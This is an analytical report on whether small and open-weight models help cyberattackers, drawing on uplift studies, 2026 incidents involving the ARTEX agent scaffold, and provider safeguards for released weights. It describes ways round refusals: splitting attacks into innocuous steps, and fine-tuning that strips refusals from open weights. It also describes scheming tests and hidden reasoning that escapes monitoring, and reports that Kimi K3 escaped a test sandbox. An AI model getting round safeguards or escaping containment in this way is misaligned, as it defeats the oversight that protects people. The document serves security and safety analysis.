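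Britain's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell such a product, reached a similar conclusion about large open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long ones. One long test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even though the network had no active defenders. Since GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, a model small enough to fit on a home graphics card is unlikely to finish the attack.

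Small models don't have much of a price advantage either. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large open-weight model, although DeepSeek didn't get as far. So an attacker who needs skill can rent a much stronger model for very little money.

### Do beginners get further with AI?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research should focus on measuring uplift with human users. Two recent studies gave people with little hacking experience help from AI, both using frontier or other hosted models from 2025.

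In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied "script kiddies", attackers with little skill who rely on other people's code. They split eight simple attacks that such a person might try into steps that look harmless on their own. Much like the phone agents, the ten models they tested, from four families, rarely refused these steps, even though the same models recognised the safety concerns when asked separately. Most of the models produced working code.

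The researchers then gave model-written code to some of 38 novices and let others use only the internet. Over 101 attempts, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The group with the code did better in seven of the eight tasks, and weaker participants gained most. A second analysis was less conclusive, with an estimated 59% chance that a person with the code would do better than one without it and an interval of 46% to 72%, which includes an even chance. The novices also received finished code, so they did not have to obtain it from a model themselves.

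A larger trial at the research organisation RAND found that AI helped less. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to leading AI models and asked everyone to carry out three complete attacks. Most differences in completion were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Most of the novices' gain came on the first questions, so the models seem to have helped them more with getting started than with the attack itself.

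Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times, which slowed them down. A local model that never refuses would remove that delay, but it would also give weaker help. Nobody has run a trial to find out which effect is larger by comparing novices who use a small local model, a hosted model, or only ordinary tools. A trial today would need newer models than the 2025 ones in these studies, because the agents of late 2026 can carry out much more of an attack by themselves, so a beginner might need to understand less of it.

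### Where small models matter most

Small models are most useful to a wrongdoer when the task is easy, failure has few consequences and the volume would attract a provider's attention. Spam, scams, fake reviews and scraping mostly fit that description, while a skilled intrusion does not. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is consistent with this, although its figures are modelled estimates, not test results. It estimates how AI changes the total number of attacks (attackers multiplied by attempts per attacker). That number rises most in its phishing and data breach scenarios and falls in its espionage scenario.

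Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle to large-scale abuse. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) measured the computing power needed to generate the text, images and audio for past disinformation campaigns, voice-cloning scams and similar schemes, using models under 30 billion parameters. Consumer-grade hardware would be enough for nearly all of them. Puri acknowledges that this does not prove models of that size are good enough to make the campaigns succeed. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested part of that question and found that small models could maintain consistent political personas. The remaining difficulty was connecting the model to accounts and platforms, which still takes some technical skill.

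Going by the phone study, GUI-Owl would need roughly 42 hours on one phone to submit the fraudster's two thousand invented claims, if the form were about as hard as the study's tasks. Gemini would cost about $500 for the same number, so the fraudster would care more about privacy than about saving money.

Sun and colleagues did not compare their agents with ordinary scripts, which a fraudster who can program might use instead. None of their 34 subcategories covers creating fake accounts, which a fraudster might need first. Small agents would probably make the most difference to people who cannot write a script, have the patience to set up a local model, and worry about a provider watching them.

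## Have cheap models changed real attacks, and can defenders keep up?

In the best-documented AI attack of autumn 2026, the attacker rented cheap models that were probably too large for a laptop. The attack also relied on a scaffold called ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a team of agents to carry out a penetration test (an attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses). ARTEX works with any language model. A Chinese security engineer released it in July for learning and authorised testing. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI alert described in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

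### The South Korean banks

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October, according to *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* by the cloud security writer Vehent (2026). The banks in the news included Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana. The attacks exposed customers' personal and credit card data, and some caused outages.

The security company CrowdStrike traced the activity to two servers and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left folders containing ARTEX settings and AI session records open to the internet. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the main model was DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through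 the Claude Code scaffold. DeepSeek and GLM have open weights, and Vehent classifies the models as mid-tier.

The attackers used old methods. The compromised systems included a loan inquiry service for brokers and a mobile work system for bank employees. Vehent attributes the breaches to services that did not properly check who was allowed to see which records, a flaw security engineers have been reporting for twenty years. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports much the same view from CrowdStrike.

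CrowdStrike believes that the attacker reached DeepSeek through a reseller of access to hosted models, according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). Vehent argues that open weights mattered most in this attack, because a provider cannot suspend an attacker who runs the model on their own machines. That is true of open weights in general, but this attacker probably didn't run the model themselves. The reseller, which may have asked its customer few questions, weakened the barrier of permission, and a reseller can do the same for a closed model. The barrier of visibility had not disappeared, since the attacker's carelessness gave investigators a detailed record.

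It is harder to tell how much expertise the attacker needed. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. The age comes from the attacker's request for the AI to draft a security researcher's résumé, and the details in that request could be false or belong to somebody else. If they are accurate, the attacker probably had some training, and AI helped a capable person attack more targets rather than enabling a beginner to break into a bank. Nobody has confirmed who the attacker was, how far the breaches went or how much data the attacker took.

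### ConnectWise

Two weeks later, Microsoft described a larger campaign by a far more experienced attacker in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state and active since 2021. The group had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September.

The group began with password spraying, which means trying likely passwords on many accounts. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that over four days in October, the group targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations and made more than 151,000 login attempts without success. The next day it moved on to ConnectWise, whose software many IT service companies use to look after their customers' computers. Customers had already given ConnectWise's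 backup service access to their Microsoft 365 systems. The attackers stole the service's credentials and used them to reach more than 2,250 of those systems, though Microsoft has not said how many they compromised.

Headlines featured the peak rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, but the 151,000 failures averaged about 26 per minute over four days. At the peak rate, they would have taken 52 minutes. Ordinary scripts have been able to guess passwords quickly for decades, so the rate is weak evidence of what AI added.

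The time to a successful break-in is better evidence. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that, in several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. But most of its attempts failed. In the password campaign, nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, a familiar defence that blocks an account after too many wrong guesses.

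Storm-0940 already had money and expertise, so it mainly gained speed. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, reports signs of scripted tools that a human operator was still steering. Neither Kapko nor Greig names the model behind the agents, so the ConnectWise attack can't be counted as evidence about small, large, open or closed models.

### Were any of the models small?

A few other cases come closer to the scenario researchers warned about. In June 2025, Google's threat intelligence group found malware from APT28, a Russian hacking group, that queried a language model for commands during operations against Ukraine. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, is small enough to run on a home graphics card, but the malware used a copy hosted by Hugging Face. According to Vehent, Google has also observed a group linked to China running open-weight models in cloud accounts the group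 had broken into, so the victims paid for the computing.

North Korea's Kimsuky group went further towards keeping its AI use private. According to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026), the South Korean security company Genians found that the group had built three local set-ups for language models, with the programs Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. These programs can work offline, so no provider sees the questions. Genians also analysed decoy documents from Kimsuky's attacks, on subjects such as investment and game development, and found them so alike in structure and style that it suspects an automated system with generative AI produced them. Small models do this kind of easy, repetitive writing well, but the documents don't show which model wrote them.

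At the other extreme, Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which one person used frontier models and a set of agents, and left the victim an eighty-page security audit. The attack took under ten hours, while Unit 42, the team that investigated, estimates that a human crew would need about two weeks.

| Case | Model | Small enough for a home computer? | Where it ran |
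|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek v4.1-flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 | Probably not | DeepSeek probably through a reseller |
| ConnectWise | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| APT28 malware | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Yes | Hugging Face's service |
| Hijacked cloud accounts | Open-weight models | Not known | The victims' cloud accounts |
| Kimsuky | Open-source models | Probably | The group's own set-ups |
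| Ransomware in ten hours | Frontier models | No | Not known |

The only model known to be small ran on a company's servers, and the sizes of the models that attackers ran privately are uncertain. So none of these cases confirms that an attacker has carried out an attack with a small, capable agent running on their own machine. Such attacks may still have happened, since investigators usually learn about a local model only if they get hold of the attacker's files.

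The cases also provide little evidence that AI has led complete beginners to carry out attacks. Four of the six involve groups that governments or security companies link to a state, and the person behind the bank attacks may have had security training.

### What the official warnings and counts show

In March 2026, Microsoft reported in *AI as tradecraft* that criminals mostly used AI to produce text, code and media. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft had not yet seen them use agents on a large scale. By October, a Microsoft executive was describing "a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks" and calling the ConnectWise attack one of many.

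Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the change on 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and ARTEX was attracting the most attention. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the lower costs to freely available scaffolds combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission. The NCSC's explanation does not depend on the models being small.

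The agency also stressed that none of the weaknesses was new and that a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents used. The scaffolds still helped attackers because they work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, at least until somebody builds a stealthier version. The NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

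The most striking count comes from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't separate those from the rest. It also counts reports, not break-ins, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many organisations to file reports.

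American agencies have published warnings but no comparable count. The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had been using AI against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the victims or the attackers. Earlier that week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI says people still choose the targets and supervise the agents.

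ARTEX also shows how hard it is to take back an open release. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October, blaming misuse. ThreatRoundup cites The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) for a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and authorised testers, so this isn't a count of attackers, but it shows that the tool kept spreading. Efforts to limit automated attacks have to consider scaffolds as well as models, and a scaffold is an ordinary program that people can copy in seconds.

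The timing suggests that the scaffold mattered a great deal. Cheap open models had been available long before July, and the rise in attacks began within about two months of ARTEX's release. But the models were also improving over the same period, so the timing alone can't show how much of the rise came from the scaffold and how much from better models.

### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

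Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to it because of its hacking ability. The announcement started an argument about what would happen if anyone could download a model that strong.

In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have increased the number of attacks, but as an acceleration of existing risks rather than a sudden jump. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level of ability, and that its weights had been public for over a month with little sign of serious harm. Lambert added that those who warned against open weights had made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

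Then came a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people named "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and quoted three warnings from April:

- Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".
- Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security.
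- The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected Mythos to give attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all software, and wrote, "It would be chaos."

Lambert found the first two exaggerated and the third more reasonable, since there had been some chaos, though so far mainly for companies that run large digital products. Lambert largely stood by the original argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. Lambert now expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

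The autumn attacks support Lambert on one point. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC saw nothing that attackers couldn't have done before, which in Lambert's terms is an acceleration.

But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what an open Mythos would have done in April. Software makers had months to find and fix flaws with strong AI before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and they issued fixes at record rates. An open Mythos would have reached attackers before most of those fixes existed. If the delay is why little happened, it supports holding back the strongest models for a while.

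GLM-5.3 also may not have matched Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the earlier GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models on long attacks than on short tasks, so a model can catch up on many tests and still fail to complete an intrusion. A month is also not long for criminals to build new tools around a model. Attacks were already rising when Lambert first wrote, but most of the official warnings came later.

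GLM-5.2 is far too large for a home computer, and nobody in the dispute suggests that its successor is small, so the arguments on both sides have little to do with models that run on laptops. A small model with the same ability would worry both sides more, because attackers could use it without renting a server.

### The race between finding and fixing flaws

An attacker may need only one weakness, while a defender has to deal with all of them. If a system has 50 exploitable flaws and its owner has a 95% chance of fixing each one in time, the chance of fixing them all is

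0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

Finding a flaw is seldom enough, though. In an experiment Lambert describes, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws and combine them into possible attacks. The model produced a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page and do something useful with the files. Each further step can fail or give the attacker away. If an attack takes four steps and each has an even chance of success, only one attempt in sixteen succeeds.

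Defenders also have a head start, because a software company can search its own source code for flaws before it releases a product, while outsiders often have to work without the code. Companies seem to be using this advantage. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

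A fix protects people only after they install it, and the delay is called the patch gap. The fix can itself help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Suppose half of the remaining users install an update every h days. The share still exposed after t days is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If h is seven days, meaning half of the remaining unpatched users update each week, an attacker who needs two weeks to turn a published fix into a working attack finds 25% of users still exposed. If AI shortens that work to one day, 91% are still exposed. To bring that back down to 25%, h would have to fall to 12 hours.

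On 1 December, after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A web browser that updates itself can come close to that speed, but a hospital scanner or an old office router may go years without an update, and manufacturers no longer make updates for some devices.

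However, faster updates would not have stopped the attacks on the Korean banks or ConnectWise. Those attacks used stolen credentials and services that revealed too much information, problems that an organisation has to fix in its own systems. Discoveries of new flaws have risen sharply while AI attacks have also increased, but so far the link between the two looks weak.

### Can defenders use the same models?

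Defenders can use cheap, open models too, and Lambert thinks open models bring some balance between attack and defence. Security teams can also run these models locally, which helps because their most useful material is often the hardest to share. A bank's logs contain customers' names and account numbers, and its unpublished code may contain flaws an attacker could exploit. With a local model, an analyst can examine both without sending them to another company.

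Small models can already do some defensive work. Normann, Happe and colleagues trained an agent to gain full control of Linux machines, and it costs so little to run that an administrator could use a similar one to test their servers every night. It would catch the kinds of weakness it had practised on and probably miss many others. Repairs made by agents would need closer checking, because even the best agents in *SecProbe* failed to fully repair most of the vulnerable programs.

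Log analysis is a promising use of models in defense because attackers with agents can hide among normal traffic. Vehent notes that no single request to the Korean banks looked unusual, but several weak signs appeared together. One session might access an unusual number of records, go through record numbers in a regular pattern, collect sensitive details in bulk, or send the same kind of query as sessions from many other addresses.

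Suppose each of these four signs appears in 1% of normal sessions and 80% of malicious ones, independently of the others, and that a bank has a million normal sessions a day. An alarm based on one particular sign would go off falsely 10,000 times a day. An alarm that needs at least three of the four would go off falsely about four times a day and still catch 82% of malicious sessions. Real signs are not independent. For example, an auditor downloading a year of records would show several at once, so there would be more false alarms. An ordinary program can count the signs, and the language model would read the surrounding records and help an analyst decide which alarms matter.

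Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A mistake by an attacker's agent usually just wastes an attempt, but a defender's agent that wrongly blocks an account or shuts down a server could stop a hospital from working. A person therefore needs to check its decisions, which for now limits how much a defender gains from having the same model as an attacker.

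This limit affects small organisations most. A charity that takes aid applications through a web form may have nobody who could install a local model, let alone judge its warnings overnight. Even if the model weights are free, the charity would still have to pay an analyst. Large banks and software companies can pay for both, so wider access to models may help them keep up while smaller organisations fall further behind.

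Many small organisations pay an outside company to manage their computers instead. Such a company could spread the cost of one model and a few analysts over hundreds of customers, but it is also an attractive target, as the ConnectWise attack showed. Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that makes management software for these providers, told Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, that providers used to make some mistakes and get by on luck. He said the speed of AI attacks has removed "any margin of error" for providers that are weak on the basics. Their customers usually can't tell which providers those are.

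## Which safeguards still work when the user holds the weights?

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, watch what they do and close their accounts. Vehent lists several examples. Microsoft and OpenAI disabled accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups in February 2024. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks. Anthropic shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that ran roughly 80 to 90% autonomously. These actions all depended on the attackers being customers, and someone who runs a model locally isn't one.

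Other safeguards depend less on hosting. What happens to each one after the weights reach a user's machine depends mainly on who applies it:

| Who applies it | Safeguard | What happens on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, while hosting | Identity checks, monitoring, bans | Disappears |
| Provider, before release | Training the model to refuse | Comes with the weights, but users can remove it |
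| Provider, before release | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Comes with the weights, though further training may restore the skill |
| Provider, before release | Staged access | Ends once the weights are public |
| Deployer | Sandbox, tool limits, review, tests | Works only if the user wants it |
| Website or system the agent acts on | Rate limits, proof of identity, permissions | Works as before |

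### Does caution transfer along with skill?

A model learns to refuse during training, so its refusals come with the weights. A freshly downloaded model declines roughly the same requests as it would on its developer's servers, without any extra filters the developer runs there. But users can remove refusals from open weights, so Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* does not treat refusals as a durable safeguard. Training can also weaken them unintentionally.

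In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three small open-weight models on recordings of harmless web tasks. They tested each model before and after training, using ordinary tasks from a shortened version of WebArena and harmful ones from a new test called WebDojo.

| Before → after training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
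|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models became much more likely to complete a harmful task after training, but not all for the same reason. Llama refused far less often. Qwen refused more often but still completed four times as many harmful tasks, presumably because it had become better at using websites. GLM's refusals rose slightly, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 63 tasks, so the rise amounts to one more refused task. Hahm and colleagues describe refusals as falling consistently, which is true of their coding test but not of this one.

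A rough calculation for Llama separates the effect of fewer refusals from that of greater skill. Of the harmful tasks it did not refuse, Llama completed 35% before training (23.8 out of 68.3) and 67% afterwards (61.9 out of 92.1). If only its refusals had changed, it would have completed about 0.92 × 35% = 32% of all the harmful tasks. If only its skill had changed, it would have completed about 0.68 × 67% = 46%. Greater skill therefore explains more of the rise from 24% to 62% than fewer refusals do, assuming that the tasks Llama used to refuse were about as hard as the rest. Even if a developer restored every lost refusal, the agent would still be more dangerous than before training because it would be more capable.

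On RedCode-Exec, a test of harmful coding tasks, refusals fell in all three models after training on harmless code, and also in two closed models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%. Customers can train these closed models only through the provider's service, so having the provider host a model doesn't by itself prevent the drop in refusals.

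Training on harmless recordings of completed tasks probably makes refusals less likely by changing how the model begins its responses. Before training, every one of Llama's refusals on the web test started with "I cannot". The recordings never start that way, because each one shows an agent receiving an instruction and acting on it. Training on them makes the model more likely to begin with an action, whatever the instruction. Because the probabilities of all possible openings add up to one, a refusal becomes less likely.

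Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, so the odds of refusal are 9 to 1. If training makes an action twenty times as likely relative to a refusal, and this carries over to the harmful request, the odds become 9 to 20 and the model refuses only 31% of the time. For a request it used to refuse 60% of the time, the refusal rate drops to 7%.

The usual way of selecting recordings also removes any refusals by the teacher. Li and colleagues kept only passing attempts for imitation, and for DAgger and on-policy distillation they dropped every attempt that ended without a valid patch. An agent that refuses a request submits no patch, so these filters remove refusals along with failures. They probably removed few or none here, because the tasks were ordinary bug reports. But a student trained on filtered attempts cannot learn from its teacher when to refuse, however cautious the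 teacher is. Li and colleagues did not report refusals before or after training, and Hahm and colleagues find that agent developers often overlook safety in this way.

Hahm and colleagues tried to restore refusals by controlling how the agent's response begins. When they made Llama start every response with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had a language model propose other openings and kept those that best preserved both refusals and skill. They report that this raised refusals by an average of 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on coding tasks, and lowered ordinary performance by only 1.8%. However, the deployer has to add the opening every time the model runs. This works for a company that offers an agent to the public, but a user who runs the model and doesn't want refusals can leave the opening out.

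Screening the training data for harmful content may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes student models trained on recordings from another AI that had been told to behave badly. The students still picked up the bad behaviour after the researchers removed the harmful actions from the recordings. When the recorded AI had no such instructions, the students' behaviour depended on which model had been recorded. The tendency may be spread thinly through the data, for instance in the order of tool calls, but the researchers have not established where it lies. Even students trained on harmless recordings did worse on general safety tests, including those for toxic language and truthfulness, although their general knowledge did not suffer.

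This is a concern for the large public collections of trajectories, because someone who downloads one can inspect every action in it but may not know what instructions the publisher gave the teacher model.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives some reason to think trainers can teach a model a narrow skill without causing wider misbehaviour. It examines models that learn a bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and then start to misbehave on unrelated questions. The models mastered the narrow task before the wider misbehaviour appeared, so trainers who stopped early could keep the skill and avoid the side effect. To know when to stop, they would need to test for more than skill. The researchers could not inspect the intermediate stages of GPT-4o's training, so they reduced the size of each training adjustment to 3% of the original. That removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour and kept 97.7%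 of the performance on the task. Nobody has shown that stopping early also preserves refusals in agents trained on harmless tasks.

When one model is trained on another's outputs, a process called distillation, the teacher model's refusals may sometimes limit the student's skill even if the student doesn't learn to refuse. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, but was much worse at them than the leading American models. The article offers distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. That would make sense if closed teacher models had refused to write exploits, because Kimi K3 would then have had few examples to learn from.

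### What a provider can decide before release

A provider cannot take back published weights, so its last chance to control them comes before release. In July 2026, Thinking Machines described how it had tested two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's own tests covered knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, requests for harmful content, and misuse of the models as agents. It also paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages to check whether the models refused too much or too little.

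Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, including children. FAR.AI tried to get the model to show dangerous skills in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage, in which a model works against the people in charge of it.

The last test was the most relevant to a model that anyone can modify. Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests of dangerous skills, which shows what a user could get from a model once its refusals are gone. The altered versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks compared with existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of those models.

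That conclusion depends on the company's judgement of what counts as material. The post gives no threshold at which the company would have held the weights back, and the company acknowledges that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify each step towards release. The tests also measure what a model can do, and a trial with human users might show that it helps them more or less than the test results suggest.

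Thinking Machines also proposes releasing models in stages. A provider might first give hosted access to a few vetted users, then offer the model to the public under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. A possible intermediate stage is hosted fine-tuning, where users train a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights and can still cut off access. This offers much of the flexibility of open weights, but it wouldn't help the insurance group that could not get approval to use an outside provider, because the group would still have to send its data to one.

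The time between a model's release and the publication of its weights can be short. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days may be enough to run a set of tests, but it leaves defenders little time to act on the results.

#### Did the laptop model get the same tests?

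The models that Thinking Machines tested so thoroughly are large. *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that Inkling has 975 billion parameters and Inkling-Small has 276 billion, so even the smaller model would need about 138 GB of memory at four bits per parameter. Inkling 2 Small, from the next generation, has 594 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab launched it on 5 November as a hosted model only, and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing.

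Inkling 2 Mini, which does fit on a laptop, came out on 20 November with public weights. Thinking Machines Lab's announcement has sections on the model's abilities, design, training and monitorability, but none on misuse. TrustList, a software directory, says the model's documentation reports internal safety tests. It is unclear whether outside organisations tested the Mini before release, or whether the company trained a worst-case version as it had for Inkling.

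The monitorability tests measure whether people can still follow what the model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Inkling 2 Mini repeats its middle layers, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. With no written reasoning, an experimental version could handle tasks that would take a person 16 seconds when it made one pass through the layers, and 37 seconds when it made three. The model's written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and extra passes did not make it more prone to sabotage. These results are useful to a deployer who wants to supervise an agent, but they reveal little about what somebody could deliberately do with the model.

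One could reasonably argue for testing a small model less. If a 276-billion-parameter model wouldn't give a wrongdoer any new abilities even with its refusals removed, a model a tenth of the size probably wouldn't either, and Qwen3.8-27B was already free to download. But the Mini belongs to a newer generation, and GUI-Owl's results on phone misuse showed that size is an unreliable guide to harmful skill. Thinking Machines also wrote in July that it considers whether a release makes harmful abilities easier to use, and a model that runs unobserved on a laptop makes them easier to use than one that needs a data centre.

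#### Removing dangerous material from training

A provider can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. This safeguard should last longer than refusals, because a user cannot simply switch on a skill the model never learned.

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is far too large for any home computer. In Moonshot's controlled test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, while a version without the filtering scored 90.5%. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

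The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor, about five sixths of the 57.5 it would have gained without filtering. An attacker who could try everything twice, with independent chances of success, would raise the success rate from 81% to 96%.

Thinking Machines suggests that filtering might work better in biology because much of the dangerous knowledge there consists of specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, which a model picks up from particular documents. Early research has found that removing such documents lowers scores on tests of harmful skills and leaves other abilities intact. Hacking depends more on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, so one would expect a modest drop. Thinking Machines also cautions that a capable model might work out for itself what the filter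 removed.

A determined user could also train the skill back into the model. This can be cheap for a small model, as Normann, Happe and colleagues showed with their Linux agent, but it would cost far more for a model as large as Kimi. With a small model, filtering would mainly stop people who lack the knowledge or patience to train it further.

#### Do small steps add up?

Both companies compared their models with what already existed. Such comparisons can miss gradual increases in risk because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new open model lets attackers do 5% more than the one before, each developer may reasonably consider its own increase negligible, but after 15 releases attackers can do about twice as much (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1).

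Supporters of the marginal comparison can reply that withholding a model achieves nothing if an equally capable one is free to download. This is a good argument for one developer deciding alone, but a much weaker one for a government or an industry group, which could influence all 15 releases. Either could keep the comparison with existing models and add a fixed baseline, such as what was available two years earlier or the number of attacks that defenders can currently handle.

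Thinking Machines partly accepts this. It writes that failing to advance the frontier of dangerous ability is not enough to justify a release, and it also considers whether defences are ready. Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute limit" of cyber capabilities. This standard loosens over time, because the limit rises whenever anybody builds a better hacking model. That can happen quickly. Moonshot's own scores rose from 33% to 81% in a single generation, even with the filtering.

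### The four safeguards in the research warning

The four safeguards that Li and colleagues ask for (sandboxing, restricted tools, human review and testing) can all still be used on a home computer. They protect a careful deployer from accidents but do not stop a malicious one.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent decides that a folder of family photos is unnecessary. If the agent runs in a sandbox that contains only copies of the files it needs, it can't reach the photos. A spammer could run an agent in the same sandbox, which would protect the spammer's files but wouldn't stop the spam, because the spammer would have given the agent internet access to send it.

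A sandbox also has to be set up correctly. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that Kimi K3 used a configuration flaw to reach the internet during a security test in Britain, causing no direct harm. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) adds that the model did not try to hack anything once it was out, but that this may not mean it is safer, because the answers to its test were freely available online. If professional testers can leave a gap in a sandbox, a home user following a short installation guide can too.

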